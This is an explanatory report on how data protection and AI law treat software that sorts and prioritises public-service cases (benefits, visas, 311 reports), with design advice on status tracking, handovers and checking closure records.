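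According to the passage of the judgment (C-203/22) quoted by datenschutz notizen, the organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and intelligibly. Because of the word "actually", a general account of how such systems usually work is not enough. The person must be able to tell which of their data the software used and how. Handing over the algorithm does not satisfy the duty, because hardly anyone could learn from it why they got their result. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the outcome.

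That suggestion works quite well for the word-weight classifier in Enschede, where staff can recalculate the scores without a particular word. It is harder to follow with a large language model. An agency needs a full log to rerun the case with one detail changed, and it may have to repeat the run several times if the output varies.

An organisation can't refuse to explain automated sorting just by claiming trade secrets. It has to give the material it says is protected to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests. Whether people can see source code is a separate dispute.

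### A pothole, a letter and a visa under the GDPR

Software that puts a pothole report in the wrong category may delay the repair by weeks, but the resident's legal position stays the same, and a delayed road repair is rarely as serious for one person as losing a loan, so Article 22 of the GDPR almost certainly does not apply. The city must still explain in general terms how it uses the resident's data and provide a copy on request, but the GDPR does not require it to explain why the software chose "road surface" over "drains".

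The benefit letter is a harder case. If an agency in an EU country used the same kind of scanner as the Department for Work and Pensions, a person would make a decision on the flagged letters but not on the unflagged ones. The people who wrote the unflagged letters would have the best argument that software alone decided something about them, but they would also be the least likely to find out.

People whose letters were not flagged would still have to show that the effect on them was significant. The agency would reply that their letters go through the ordinary process, so they lose nothing they were entitled to. That is a reasonable answer for a change of address, but a much weaker one for someone who writes that they have no money for food, if a flag would have brought the letter to a specialist weeks sooner. The letters also contain health information, so the stricter conditions on sensitive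 data would apply if the scanner's output counted as a decision.

A visa decision clearly has legal effects, so the dispute would be about the official's role. Suppose, with invented figures, that software marks 1,000 applications as high-risk and officers refuse 600 of them, while they refuse only 50 of 1,000 applications marked low-risk. Officers may be relying on the mark, or the software may have correctly picked out the weaker applications. The agency could find out by removing the mark from a random sample of the high-risk files. If officers still refuse about 60 percent, the mark has little influence. If they refuse 30 percent, the mark accounts for about half of the refusals in the high-risk group, and it is hard to call the mark preparation for the officer's decision.

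Even that would be weaker evidence than in the SCHUFA case, where almost every low score led to a refusal. The Court has not set a threshold percentage. A queue that affects only waiting time would be weaker evidence still, unless the delay itself caused serious harm, such as a missed university term.

The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. One would clarify that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it, which would matter little to public bodies. Another would let organisations refuse access requests made for purposes other than protecting the requester's data. That could affect anyone who uses Article 15 to find out what is happening to their case, as many immigration applicants do with similar rights in Canada. The proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments that became law in July 2026, and the GDPR's current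 wording applies until the European Parliament and the Council adopt a new one.

### What the AI Act counts as high-risk

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that put a system in this class, in eight areas. Three of the uses concern the handling of cases:

- evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, or granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them
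- classifying emergency calls, or setting priorities for sending police, fire and medical services
- helping officials examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits, and related complaints

Software that sorts pothole reports is not high-risk, however often it makes mistakes, because pothole reports are not on the list. Some of this software is not even AI under the Act because it only carries out human instructions. Examples are a table in which staff have assigned each category to a department and a rule that closes a case at a preset deadline. The GDPR is not limited to AI and can apply to a simple rule.

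The details depend largely on the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026). The consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy.

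Under the GDPR, a meaningful human check takes the software out of Article 22. The Commission, however, considers that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, so a system remains high-risk under the AI Act even if an official checks its output. An agency that adds reviewers to avoid Article 22 may therefore have met only one of the AI Act's requirements.

### "Preparatory" has a narrow meaning

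The European Commission's *Article 6* page lists four grounds on which the AI Act exempts a system with an Annex III use from the high-risk class. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work that a person has completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or perform a preparatory task. The exemption is meant for systems that do not materially influence the outcome.

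The Act's recitals list sorting incoming documents into categories and detecting duplicates as examples of narrow procedural tasks. The Commission reads the exemption strictly, although these examples seem to cover a good deal of triage. Software can file visa documents in fixed folders such as "identity documents" and "travel itinerary" and remain exempt. It loses the exemption if it labels some documents as more useful than others, or scores or ranks them in a way that affects the assessment.

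The Commission reads "preparatory" just as narrowly. The term covers looking up the relevant legal provisions for an official, because the result is general information, but not recommending an outcome or evaluating the particular case, even if an official makes the decision afterwards. So an agency can't rely on the exemption merely because its software runs before the official starts work.

The exemption never applies if the system profiles people. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, finances, reliability or likely behaviour. Using applicants' age and address to predict who is likely to commit fraud is profiling, while sorting them by age may not be.

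An agency also can't avoid the requirement by splitting its software into parts. The Commission assesses several components as one system if together they materially influence a decision about someone, including when AI agents carry out linked tasks. If an agent files an application, summarises the evidence, ranks it and passes it to an official, the agency therefore can't claim the exemption for the filing step alone. A separately run filing tool that feeds nothing into the assessment could still qualify.

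The software's provider decides whether an exemption applies. It must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping this registration, but according to Cooley, Parliament and the Council kept it in a simplified form. The provider names the ground for the exemption in its entry but no longer has to summarise the reasons for it. Entries on migration and law enforcement go into a non-public part of the database.

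### Benefits, emergency calls and visas under the AI Act

The Commission's examples on benefits come closer than anything in the GDPR to answering whether sorting is a decision. Software that only identifies which office or official should assess an application falls outside Annex III. Software that assesses and prioritises applications for unemployment support is high-risk, because it influences the "granting, timing or effective access" to the benefit. The word "timing" means that the Commission regards a place in the queue as something that can affect access to a benefit.

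Flagging a benefit application for a fraud check is high-risk too, even though a human case handler then takes over. The flag can lead to further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal.

A tool that assigns a theme to a benefit letter, such as "change of address", would probably remain outside the high-risk class. A scanner that looks for letters from vulnerable people is harder to classify. It doesn't assess anyone's eligibility, which suggests that it is not an Annex III use. But in a comparable example, the Commission treats software that identifies people who need preventive care as outside Annex III only if nobody uses the output to prioritise or otherwise influence access to the service. The letter scanner is meant to set priorities. If it falls within Annex III, it would be unlikely to qualify for the exemption, since finding signs of illness or financial hardship in someone's letter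 looks very much like profiling.

According to the European Commission, software that listens to queued emergency calls and alerts staff to the life-threatening ones is high-risk, even though a person decides whom to answer first. Software that helps staff understand a poor-quality call by transcribing it and picking out relevant keywords, without classifying the call, is not high-risk. The distinction depends on whether the software indicates how urgent a call is.

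A 311 system takes non-emergency reports, so analyzing the same words there would usually fall outside the emergency category. That could change if a European city also used its software to spot emergencies among ordinary reports and pass them to the fire service, because the software would then have an additional purpose.

The Commission allows software to check whether visa applications are complete and to sort files for administrative handling "based on public and objective criteria". The software must not assess the content of applications or determine which procedure applies. An agency that keeps its sorting criteria secret is therefore not covered by this example. Software that uses the content of a live application to flag evidence, set priorities or recommend next steps counts as helping with the examination and is high-risk.

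The exemption doesn't always depend on how much the software affects the applicant. Detecting an incomplete form and starting its return to the applicant can qualify as a narrow procedural task. A wrongly returned form might delay someone more than a low place in the queue would, but the Commission's test is mostly whether the software assesses the merits of the case.

Software that tells visa applicants the status of their application is outside Annex III because it serves the applicant and does not help the authority examine anything. The AI Act's high-risk rules therefore give an agency no reason not to provide status updates.

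### The right to an explanation, and when it starts

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output, even if the decision was not fully automated. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that this duty falls on the organisation using the system, not the company that made it.

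A rejected benefit claimant whose application the software had flagged could therefore ask what part the flag played. Someone still waiting might find this harder, because Article 86 also refers to a decision, and the agency could argue that it has not made one yet. The Act separately requires agencies to tell people when they are subject to a high-risk system, even one that only assists with decisions. So while they wait, applicants may have a right to know that software ranked their application but no right yet to an explanation of how it did so.

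Most of these rules are not yet in effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026, as the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* confirms. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The right to an explanation therefore seems to cover few or no systems for its first 16 months.

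Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring high-risk systems that were in service before December 2027 into line with the Act. The Act's duties apply to these systems earlier only if their design changes significantly after December 2027. The 2030 deadline appears in the regulation's paragraph on systems already in use, so the safer reading is that a benefit agency introducing a new ranking tool in 2028 has to comply from the start, although Cooley presents 2030 as the deadline for high-risk systems meant for public authorities in general.

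The same paragraph covers the whole Act, presumably including Article 86. If so, someone whose claim goes through an older, unchanged system might have to wait until 2030 for the right to an explanation. Until then, the GDPR remains the main source of such a right in EU law, and a country's administrative law may also require agencies to give reasons.

### Britain, Canada and the United States

Other governments require explanations in different circumstances. The table compares what triggers each set of rules and how much difference a human check makes.

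| Rules | What the software must do | Does a meaningful human check take it outside the rules? | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Take a decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Usually, unless the official draws strongly on its score | Information about the logic; in many cases human review |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Produce output for such a decision, within an Annex III use | No | An explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements |
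| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Take a decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Yes | Information about the decision, human review and a chance to contest it |
| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Make an administrative decision or assist the official who makes it | No | Notice beforehand and an explanation afterwards, depending on the level of impact |
| US federal government, memo M-25-21 | Serve as a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | No | Human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate |

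The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new provisions came into force in February 2026. They generally allow fully automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, and keep tighter limits on the use of sensitive data. A decision is fully automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. British courts can take account of the SCHUFA ruling but don't have to follow it.

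The best British argument that triage is itself a decision predates the Act. In April 2024 the legal charity Public Law Project wrote to the Department for Work and Pensions, threatening a court challenge to two uses of automation in Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. One was a machine-learning model that flags possibly fraudulent applications for advance payments. The department said that caseworkers review every flagged application with the same rigour, without knowing why the model flagged it.

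Public Law Project replied that nobody is involved when the model chooses whom to investigate, so that choice is an automated decision whatever a caseworker decides later. This argument has some force, because an applicant who needs an advance may be unable to wait for a review. However, the letter's argument under Article 22 is incomplete. It describes the triage as profiling, but the article also requires a decision with significant effects, and the letter does not separately explain how a review affects applicants who eventually get their money.

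The charity had a better route in ordinary public law, which requires agencies to publish the policies that guide their decisions and to act fairly, whether software or a caseworker takes the final decision. The letter also cited the department's finding of "some evidence of bias toward older claimants". If the model selects some groups more often without good reason, equality law applies to the selection itself.

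British government policy also requires departments to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, including tools that only support an official, such as the letter scanner. These records describe each tool in general, so letter writers cannot use them to find out what happened to their own letters.

Canada comes closest to removing the distinction between full and partial automation. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which was revised in 2025 and binds most federal departments, covers technology that "assists or replaces" officials' judgement. Before using such a system, a department must complete and publish an impact assessment, which places the system on one of four levels. The level determines how much testing, human involvement and explanation the system needs. The directive is government policy, not a statute, so a person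 who gets no explanation can't rely on it as an EU resident can rely on the GDPR, although a court may take it into account.

The U.S. Office of Management and Budget's memo M-25-21, issued in April 2025, replaced the Biden administration's policy on agencies' use of AI. It gave federal agencies a year to apply minimum practices, such as testing and human oversight, to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety, even if a person oversees it. A ranking that only influences when someone looks at a case would often not meet this definition. The memo contains no general right to an individual explanation. It applies only to federal agencies, so state and local law governs 311 systems such as Chicago's.

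### Visa sorting in Britain and Canada

From 2015, the British Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applications into red, amber and green streams. Officials argued that the tool only prepared cases for decision, since it allocated the work and a caseworker decided each application on its merits. But the stream determined how much scrutiny an application received, and the tool assigned streams partly by nationality.

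The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court with the help of Foxglove, a group that campaigns on technology. They argued that it discriminated by nationality and reinforced its own results. Applicants from some countries received closer scrutiny, which led to more refusals, and the refusals then helped justify treating those countries as risky.

Suppose two countries each send 1,000 equally strong applications. Officers find a reason to refuse 5 percent after a quick look and 15 percent after a thorough one. If the tool sends country A's applications to the quick stream and country B's to the thorough one, it will record 50 refusals for A and 150 for B. Country B will then look three times as risky only because officers examined its applications more closely, even if they decided every application honestly and on its merits.

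The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before the hearing, and promised a redesign. It did not accept the allegations, and no court ruled on whether streaming was a decision. The case therefore set no legal precedent, but it is good evidence that the statement "a person decides each case" can be true and still leave out most of what matters.

Canada's immigration department began using software to sort some visitor-visa applications in 2018 and expanded its use in 2022 to all those submitted from outside the country. The software relies partly on rules that machine learning derived from officers' past decisions. It can approve eligibility by itself for the most straightforward applications, and an officer then checks matters such as security and criminal records. Officers assess the rest in full. The department says the software never refuses an application or recommends refusal.

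The software cannot reject an application that no person has read. This protects applicants, but it does not make the sorting neutral. One group gets an automatic finding in its favour, while the others have to persuade an officer. If officers were harsher on some kinds of applicant in the past, rules derived from their decisions may be less likely to give similar people the automatic finding. The department's published assessment rated the system as moderate impact, the second of the directive's four levels.

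Applicants have had difficulty in court when they challenge an agency's use of software. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man who had been refused a work permit objected to the immigration department's use of Chinook, a program that displays applicants' details in a spreadsheet so that officers can work through them faster. The department says that Chinook does not use AI. The Federal Court judge accepted that software had assembled some of the input, but found that a visa officer had made the decision. The judge held that the question was whether the decision was reasonable in light of the record, whether or not AI was used.

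The ruling concerned Chinook, not the visitor-visa triage, but the same approach would make the triage hard to challenge through a single refusal. A judge who reads one file can tell whether the officer's reasons make sense, but not whether the officer would have looked for those reasons if the software had put the application in a different stream. To establish that, applicants need figures for each stream and the rules that assign applications to streams, which is roughly what the challengers in Britain were seeking. Applicants still waiting in the slower stream can challenge only the delay, because they haven't been refused.

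## Showing which department has the case and what has been done

People waiting for a decision often have no legal right to an explanation yet, but an agency can show them where their case is. To do this, it needs a record that links the person's report to the work that follows.

### One number from the report to the repair

A 311 office and the department that does the repairs often use different software, so the crew may not recognize a resident's case number. The first step is to store that number on every work order a department opens for the case. Chicago's software already does this, so the tracking number can be used to find all of the case's work orders.

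The second step is to agree on a short list of statuses. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that each department defines its own outcomes for work orders. For example, building inspectors mark a duplicate report "no cause", sanitation crews mark it "already completed" or cancel it, and transportation crews cancel it or mark it "problem already addressed".

Departments could keep these codes if each one matched a single public status, such as "merged with another case". "No cause" doesn't, because it also covers visits where the inspector found nothing, so the buildings department would first have to split it into two codes. The city has agreed to add a "duplicate" outcome after it forms a working group, finds the money and has its supplier change the software.

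The third step is to tie each status to an event that somebody recorded. A passing deadline is not such an event, so it should only alert a supervisor. Atlanta's software closes the case instead. The list below would cover most reports.

| Status | Event that triggers it | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Received | The report gets a case number | Intake software |
| Sent to a named unit | Software or an employee assigns the case | Intake software or 311 staff |
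| Accepted | The unit confirms that the case is its job | An employee of the unit |
| Inspected | Someone visits the site or reads the file and notes what they found | The inspector or case officer |
| Scheduled | A work order gets a crew and a planned date | The unit's planner |
| Waiting, with the reason | Work can't go on without something specific, such as a part or an answer from the resident | The planner or case officer |
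| Done, with evidence | The crew finishes the last work order and attaches a photo or note | The crew, or the case officer for a letter or application |
| Closed without work, with the reason | An employee decides not to act | A supervisor |
| Merged with another case | Someone confirms that both reports concern the same problem | 311 staff |
| Passed to an outside body | That body acknowledges the referral | 311 staff |

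An "accepted" status makes it possible to find cases that nobody is working on. A Boston resident, Dominic Doyle, reported a pothole on his street in April and again in May, and the city closed the second report a day later without a repair. The construction inspection unit and the highway yard each thought the other would fill the hole, according to NBC Boston. With an "accepted" status, the city could have listed every case it had sent to a unit but no unit had taken on.

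Giving the reason in a status update matters most when an agency does nothing. *311 Customer Service* (Austin Office of the City Auditor, 2020) describes a case in which someone reported that a three-year-old had tripped on uneven pavement. Public works staff judged the pavement uneven but "not unsafe", and apparently made no repair. A status of "inspected, uneven, below our repair standard" would tell a parent what to dispute, which "closed" would not.

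The same statuses work for visa applications and benefit letters with small changes. "Inspected" becomes "reviewed by an officer", and "done" comes with the decision and its reasons.

The fourth step is to send the resident an update when the status changes, naming the unit, what it did and what comes next. Several changes within an hour can go into one message. But the update is only as current as the record, and Chicago has never set a deadline for departments to enter finished work. Storing the times of both the repair and the entry would show how far behind the records are.

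Crews also need suitable tools. Chicago's graffiti crews use an app that cannot show them the resident's photo or send photos back to the 311 system. Boston spent $150,000 in one fiscal year on major upgrades to the public and staff versions of its app, which made it easier to post photos and notes. A phone call can also keep residents informed. In San Diego, police officers who deal with homeless encampments contact the people who reported the encampments to explain what they did, and the service had one of the highest satisfaction scores among the city's common request types.

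### Handovers between departments

In Dallas, when a department can't handle a request, it closes the request as complete, and a new one opens with a new deadline. The resident receives one email about the closure and another with a new expected date, but neither explains the transfer. The Dallas City Auditor's *Audit of Communications & Customer Experience/311 Service Level Agreements* (2026) found that about 5 percent of requests were transferred this way over 18 months. At the city's 2024 volume of 590,663 requests, that would be almost 30,000 a year.

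One request about traffic markings passed back and forth between two departments four times. Each of its five versions had a target of ten business days.

| Department | Time taken | Met the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation | 1 day | Yes |
| Public works | 2 hours | Yes |
| Transportation | 22 days | No |
| Public works | 2 days | Yes |
| Transportation | 2 hours | Yes |

The city's own measure counts four of five targets as met, but the resident waited 25 business days to learn that the parking space was the property owner's responsibility.

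The system should therefore record a transfer as an event within the case, which keeps its number and original date. Dallas managers told the auditors that their software makes it difficult to change a request's type, or who is responsible for it, without creating a new request. If a city can't change this quickly, it can still show the linked requests on one page and count the days from the first report.

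Each transfer also needs a recorded reason, because without one the next department may send the case back. Auditors found no reason on file for 45 percent of the transfers they sampled, although the sanitation department consistently recorded one. That department has promised to distinguish, by the end of 2026, transfers that are planned steps in a job from those that correct a wrong category. The distinction is useful because only corrections point to a problem with intake or classification. Almost 96 percent of the department's transfers came from eight request types that need several steps by design.

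### Cases that belong to someone else

Some problems are outside the agency's territory or on someone else's property. The San Diego Office of the City Auditor's *Performance Audit of the City's Get It Done Application* (2022) describes a report of graffiti on equipment belonging to the telephone company AT&T. The city's app showed the case as both "Referred" and "Closed". The city's software emails such reports to the responsible organisation but cannot track what happens next. The auditors recommended that the city stop using "closed" for cases it has only referred.

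Boston closed a resident's report of a pothole on Truman Parkway after a day, and two weeks later the pothole was still there. A state agency maintains that road, but the city had left no note of this. Michael Dennehy, the city's interim public works commissioner, insisted that his department had told the state about potholes on another state road, but he could not prove it.

A better record would show the outside body's name and contact details, the date it acknowledged the referral, and its case number. Until the acknowledgement arrives, the case can stay at "waiting", because an unanswered email may never have reached anyone. After that, the agency can honestly say it no longer tracks the problem.

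Showing which department has a case and what has been done takes cooperation between departments as well as software. *Audit finds ongoing issues in Denver 311 operations* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Denver's 311 service and its partner agencies lack a coordinated way to manage and resolve requests, a problem the auditor's office first identified more than a decade ago.

### Personal data on public case pages

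Many cities let anyone look up any report, which can expose personal information. A photo of a blocked pavement may show a number plate or a face. The description may contain the writer's phone number, and a complaint about a noisy flat may make it obvious which neighbour complained. Of San Diego's six most common request types, only reports about homeless encampments came with progress details. An exact location is also most sensitive in those reports, because it shows where people sleep.

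Singapore avoids the problem by keeping reports private. People who use its OneService portal follow their own reports in an inbox and cannot see anyone else's, according to GovInsider's *Devil's in the details*. This protects them, but neighbours can't tell whether someone has already reported a broken light, which probably leads to more duplicates. Private reports also make it harder for outsiders to check the agency's work. The reporters who investigated Boston's potholes, for example, needed to find the cases that the city had marked as closed.

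An agency can split a case record into public and private parts. The public page would show the category, the unit, the dated statuses and an approximate location. The resident's own words, their photo and the edited staff notes would appear only after they enter the case number and a second code. The number alone is not enough if the agency issues numbers in sequence, because anyone could type in the next one. Benefit letters and visa applications should appear only behind a login.

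### What Boston's photographs changed

Boston's app, Citizens Connect, has long told users when the city closed their report. In September 2014 the city released a version that could also send them a photograph of the finished work or the crew, if the crew that closed the report had taken one.

Buell, Porter and Norton (2017), in *Surfacing the Submerged State*, an early version of a paper published in 2021, studied 21,786 users over 25 months. They compared how much each user reported before and after first receiving a photograph, and used those who had not yet received one to account for general trends. They left out the heaviest users, some of whom might have been city employees.

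The published version of *Surfacing the Submerged State* reports that people who received photographs submitted 60 percent more requests, in 38 percent more categories, over the next 13 months. The increase was about 0.4 requests a month on top of about 0.7, not counting an additional burst in the first month. The effect lasted for 11 months.

The photographs were not randomly assigned, which weakens the result. Comparing people with themselves removes lasting differences between them, such as some being keener on reporting, but not differences that coincide with receiving a photograph. Crews that bother to take one may also do better repairs, and everyone who received one had just had a problem dealt with.

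The effect also depended on how many of a person's requests the city resolved. The coefficients in the 2017 version imply the following change in monthly requests after a first photograph.

| Share of the person's requests resolved | Change in requests per month |
|---|---|
| 60 percent | about 0 |
| 84 percent | +0.6 |
| 100 percent | +0.3 |

Below 60 percent the estimate turns negative, which would mean that photographs discourage people when most of their other reports lead to no action. But only 3 percent of the users who received photographs were below 60 percent, so the evidence for this is weak.

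A second study tested opinions directly by randomly assigning 125 people from the Boston area, with an average age of 23, to one of three versions of a website about the city's service requests. One version gave only totals. Another added a map of the requests opened and closed the day before, and people who used it became 14 percent more trusting of government and 12 percent more supportive. The last version also marked the backlog on the map, and people who saw it were neither more nor less trusting than those who saw only totals. This is some reassurance for agencies that fear publishing their backlog, though groups of about 42 people are too small to rule out a modest loss of trust.

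### Better service or better opinion?

None of these results measures whether Boston made more repairs or made them sooner. Some of the evidence suggests that opinion can improve without any change in service. In the 2017 version, 554 people watched either a five-minute animation about a government building up an invented town or a clip from a video game. The animation raised trust in government, although it contained nothing about how well any real government works.

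The rise in requests is better evidence than a survey answer, because reporting a pothole takes effort. Boston also values the reports because they help crews find problems. But the studies don't show that residents got better at judging the city's work, and a misleading photograph can still persuade someone.

NBC Boston and the New England Center for Investigative Reporting checked 78 pothole cases the city had marked as closed in the same app. Crews had properly repaired 51 percent. In another 27 percent, they had filled the reported hole but left others nearby, against city policy. They had not properly repaired the remaining 23 percent. One worker had uploaded a photo taken at a different address, which Dennehy could not explain. A photo is therefore useful as evidence only if the phone records when and where it was taken, and it helps to show it next to the resident's original.

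More requests can also have drawbacks. Reports through San Diego's app and website roughly doubled, from 148,946 in 2018 to 296,209 in 2021, and users' satisfaction fell from 3.4 to 3.1 on a five-point scale. Officials attributed part of the fall to the extra requests, which the city lacked the resources to handle in time. In Sacramento, publishing more about the city's work increased participation only for a short time and unevenly across neighbourhoods, according to *Digital transparency and citizen participation*.

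### Whether a report gets a problem fixed

Ahmad, Eng and colleagues (2025) tested the 311 service itself in *Do 311 Service Request Systems Increase Responsiveness?* In February 2025, students on a city politics course in Calgary, Canada, looked for pairs of similar problems in the same neighbourhood, such as two patches of graffiti or two icy pavements. They photographed both, tossed a coin to choose which one to report to 311, and went back three to ten days later to see what had changed.

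The 250 problems were in 42 neighbourhoods. Reporting a problem made it about 26 percentage points more likely to be gone by the second visit. Since 37 percent of all problems had been resolved, this implies that roughly 50 percent of the reported problems and 24 percent of the others were resolved. The effect was about the same in richer and poorer neighbourhoods.

This is much stronger evidence than the app study, because a coin toss decided which problems were reported. The students also checked the street themselves instead of relying on the city's closure records. But the experiment covered only one city in one winter month. Graffiti, snow and ice made up 62 percent of the problems, and only 16 were potholes. With the margin of error, the effect is between about 14 and 38 points. Half of the reported problems were still there, although many repairs reasonably take longer than ten days.

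Photographs encouraged people to report more problems in Boston, and reports got problems fixed in Calgary, so photographs could in theory lead to more repairs. Nobody has tested both steps in one city, and because crews have limited hours, an extra report might bring one repair forward by delaying another. In Calgary, a crew sent to a reported problem may have had less time for an unreported one nearby, in which case the experiment overstates the benefit of reporting for the city as a whole. If the crew fixed both on the same visit, the experiment understates the benefit.

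### Why closure figures mislead

Most agencies publish only the number of cases closed and the average time taken, without photographs or field checks. A very large example is India's national complaint portal, the Centralised Public Grievance Redress and Monitoring System (CPGRAMS), which people use to complain to central ministries and state governments. It received 1,520,576 complaints between 1 January and 15 July 2026, and central ministries took 13 days on average to dispose of one, according to *CPGRAMS* (2026). The average was 157 days in 2014, according to ProKerala's *Govt's CPGRAMS becomes one of world's largest digital public grievance redressal platforms* (2026).

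In June 2026 Jitendra Singh, the minister responsible, said the government had achieved high rates of "disposal", or closure, but feedback showed that people often remained dissatisfied after officials had formally closed their complaints. *AI-HI Hybrid Model for Grievance Redressal* (2026) reports that the government is responding with a model that combines AI with human intervention.

Singh also said that complaints had risen from about 200,000 a year to nearly 2.5 million because the government responds promptly. That may be true, but some of the increase could come from people who complained again because officials had closed their first complaint without solving the problem. The total doesn't show how many complaints were repeats.

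An average closing time can fall because staff work faster or because they close cases earlier. It can also look good because it leaves out cases that are still open. If an agency closes 80 of 100 complaints in five days and leaves the other 20 untouched for a year, its average closing time is five days.

The definition of "closed" matters just as much. In Kansas City, Missouri, each department's managers chose their own, and city auditors found that the definitions ranged from creating a work order to confirming by inspection that the work was properly done. A department using the first definition could close every case within a day without repairing anything. In Edmonton, where auditors had also found several definitions, the city responded by proposing that a ticket is closed when the responsible unit has resolved the request and told every unit that can close tickets, according to Taproot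 Edmonton.

The dates can be wrong too. A New York City Council study found that 20 percent of rodent complaints to the health department were recorded as dealt with before they were submitted, CBS News reported. In Philadelphia, street crews marked hundreds of potholes as closed in one day, up to nine of them in the same minute, according to NBC Philadelphia's *Sloppy Record-Keeping on Philly Pothole Repairs Uncovered*. Michael Carroll, then the acting streets commissioner, admitted that the records were wrong and said he believed crews had sometimes waited months before closing requests in bulk. If so, the records made the city's repairs look slower than they were.

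A few database searches can find many of these errors:

- cases closed before the date of the report
- several cases in different places closed by one crew in the same minute
- cases closed at the exact moment a deadline expired
- cases marked as done without a finished work order

Such searches would not find a crew that closes one case at a plausible time without filling the hole, because someone would have to inspect the site to know.

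### Checking a sample of closed cases

Suppose a city closes 10,000 cases in a month. It draws 200 of them at random and sends someone from outside the responsible departments to each address within a few days, before a repaired pothole has time to reopen. The inspectors find that 30 of the 200 problems, or 15 percent, were not fixed.

The true share of unfixed cases among all 10,000 is probably between 11 and 21 percent. To get this range, the city works out which true shares could easily have produced 30 unfixed cases in a sample of 200. If the true share is p, the expected number in the sample is 200 × p, and the standard deviation (the typical size of the chance variation) is √(200 × p × (1 − p)). In about 95 percent of samples, the number found lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the expected number.

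| True share | Expected in 200 cases | Standard deviation | Number found in 95 percent of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7% | 21.4 | 4.4 | 13 to 30 |
| 20.6% | 41.2 | 5.7 | 30 to 52 |

The Wilson interval for the share of closed cases with unfixed problems is 10.7 to 20.6 percent, or about 1,100 to 2,100 cases for the whole month. A lower share would rarely produce as many as 30 unfixed cases in the sample, and a higher share would rarely produce as few.

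The result changes how the city should read its other figures. If it closes 95 percent of cases on time but the problem remains in 15 percent of those, it has solved only about 81 percent of the problems on time (0.95 × 0.85).

A larger sample narrows the range, to about 13 to 18 percent for 120 unfixed cases out of 800, but it does not correct bias. San Diego's auditors drew their cases from people who had answered a satisfaction survey, who may have had unusually good or bad experiences. The auditors reviewed 259 cases and could not judge 35 of them, partly because the records were old and staff had left. Of the other 224, they found that 19 percent, or about 43, had inaccurate or misleading closure details. If the details were right in all 35 unjudged cases, the share of all 259 would be 17 percent, and if they were wrong in all 35, it would be 30 percent.

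The San Diego figure also measures something slightly different, because the auditors checked whether the message was accurate as well as whether the city had fixed the problem. In one case, the street division told a resident in March 2021 that crews had recently resolved a street light fault, but the light was still awaiting repair in June 2022. In others, the city misleadingly told people that it had dealt with their missed rubbish collection when crews had only emptied the bin on the next regular day. Inspectors should therefore record both whether the problem is gone and whether the closing message was true for each case.

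Cases that software closed automatically need their own sample. If the city's software closed 500 of the 10,000 cases at a deadline, a random sample of 200 would include only about ten of them, too few to draw firm conclusions. Checking another 100 from the 500 would show whether the software is closing finished cases or abandoned ones.

The city then has to correct the failures it finds. According to the City of Kansas City, Missouri, its 311 staff review closed requests and reopen those where the work isn't finished, keeping the original creation date. If they gave each one a new date, a pothole that took two months to repair could appear in the statistics as two quick jobs.

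## Giving a date that the agency can keep

A resident who sees that the roads department has inspected a broken pavement will want to know when a crew will repair it. Agencies often answer with a single date, which may be a legal time limit, a service target or a forecast for that case. People can't plan around the date unless they know which kind it is.

| Kind of date | Basis | What it means for one case | If the agency misses it |
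|---|---|---|---|
| Legal time limit | A statute or other binding rule | The agency must decide or act by then | The person may be able to claim a payment or go to court |
| Service target | A promise about a share of all cases of one kind | The agency aims to finish most such cases by then | The agency's own policy settles what happens, if anything does |
| Forecast | Past cases and the present queue | The case will probably be finished by then | The person needs a new forecast and a reason |

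Houston uses one number for several of these purposes. Under the city's *Citywide Service Request Response Standards* (2022), every 311 request gets a "deadline date" based on a service target, which the city sets at what departments can achieve 90 percent of the time. The city also describes its targets as giving customers "an accurate and reasonable expectation" of the wait, but about nine in ten requests are finished before the date given. The date is also weak as a deadline, because nothing in the policy entitles a resident to a repair by that day.

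### What a service target promises

Liu and Garg (2024), in *Redesigning Service Level Agreements*, write a service target as a formula:

Pr(T ≤ z) ≥ β

The agency's promise can be written as Pr(T ≤ z) ≥ β, which means that the probability of a case taking no longer than z is at least β. T is the time a case takes, z is the time the agency promises, and β is the share of cases in which it aims to keep that promise. San Francisco aims to repair potholes within three days in 90 percent of cases, so z is three days and β is 0.9. Liu and Garg use a separate z for each type of problem in each neighbourhood.

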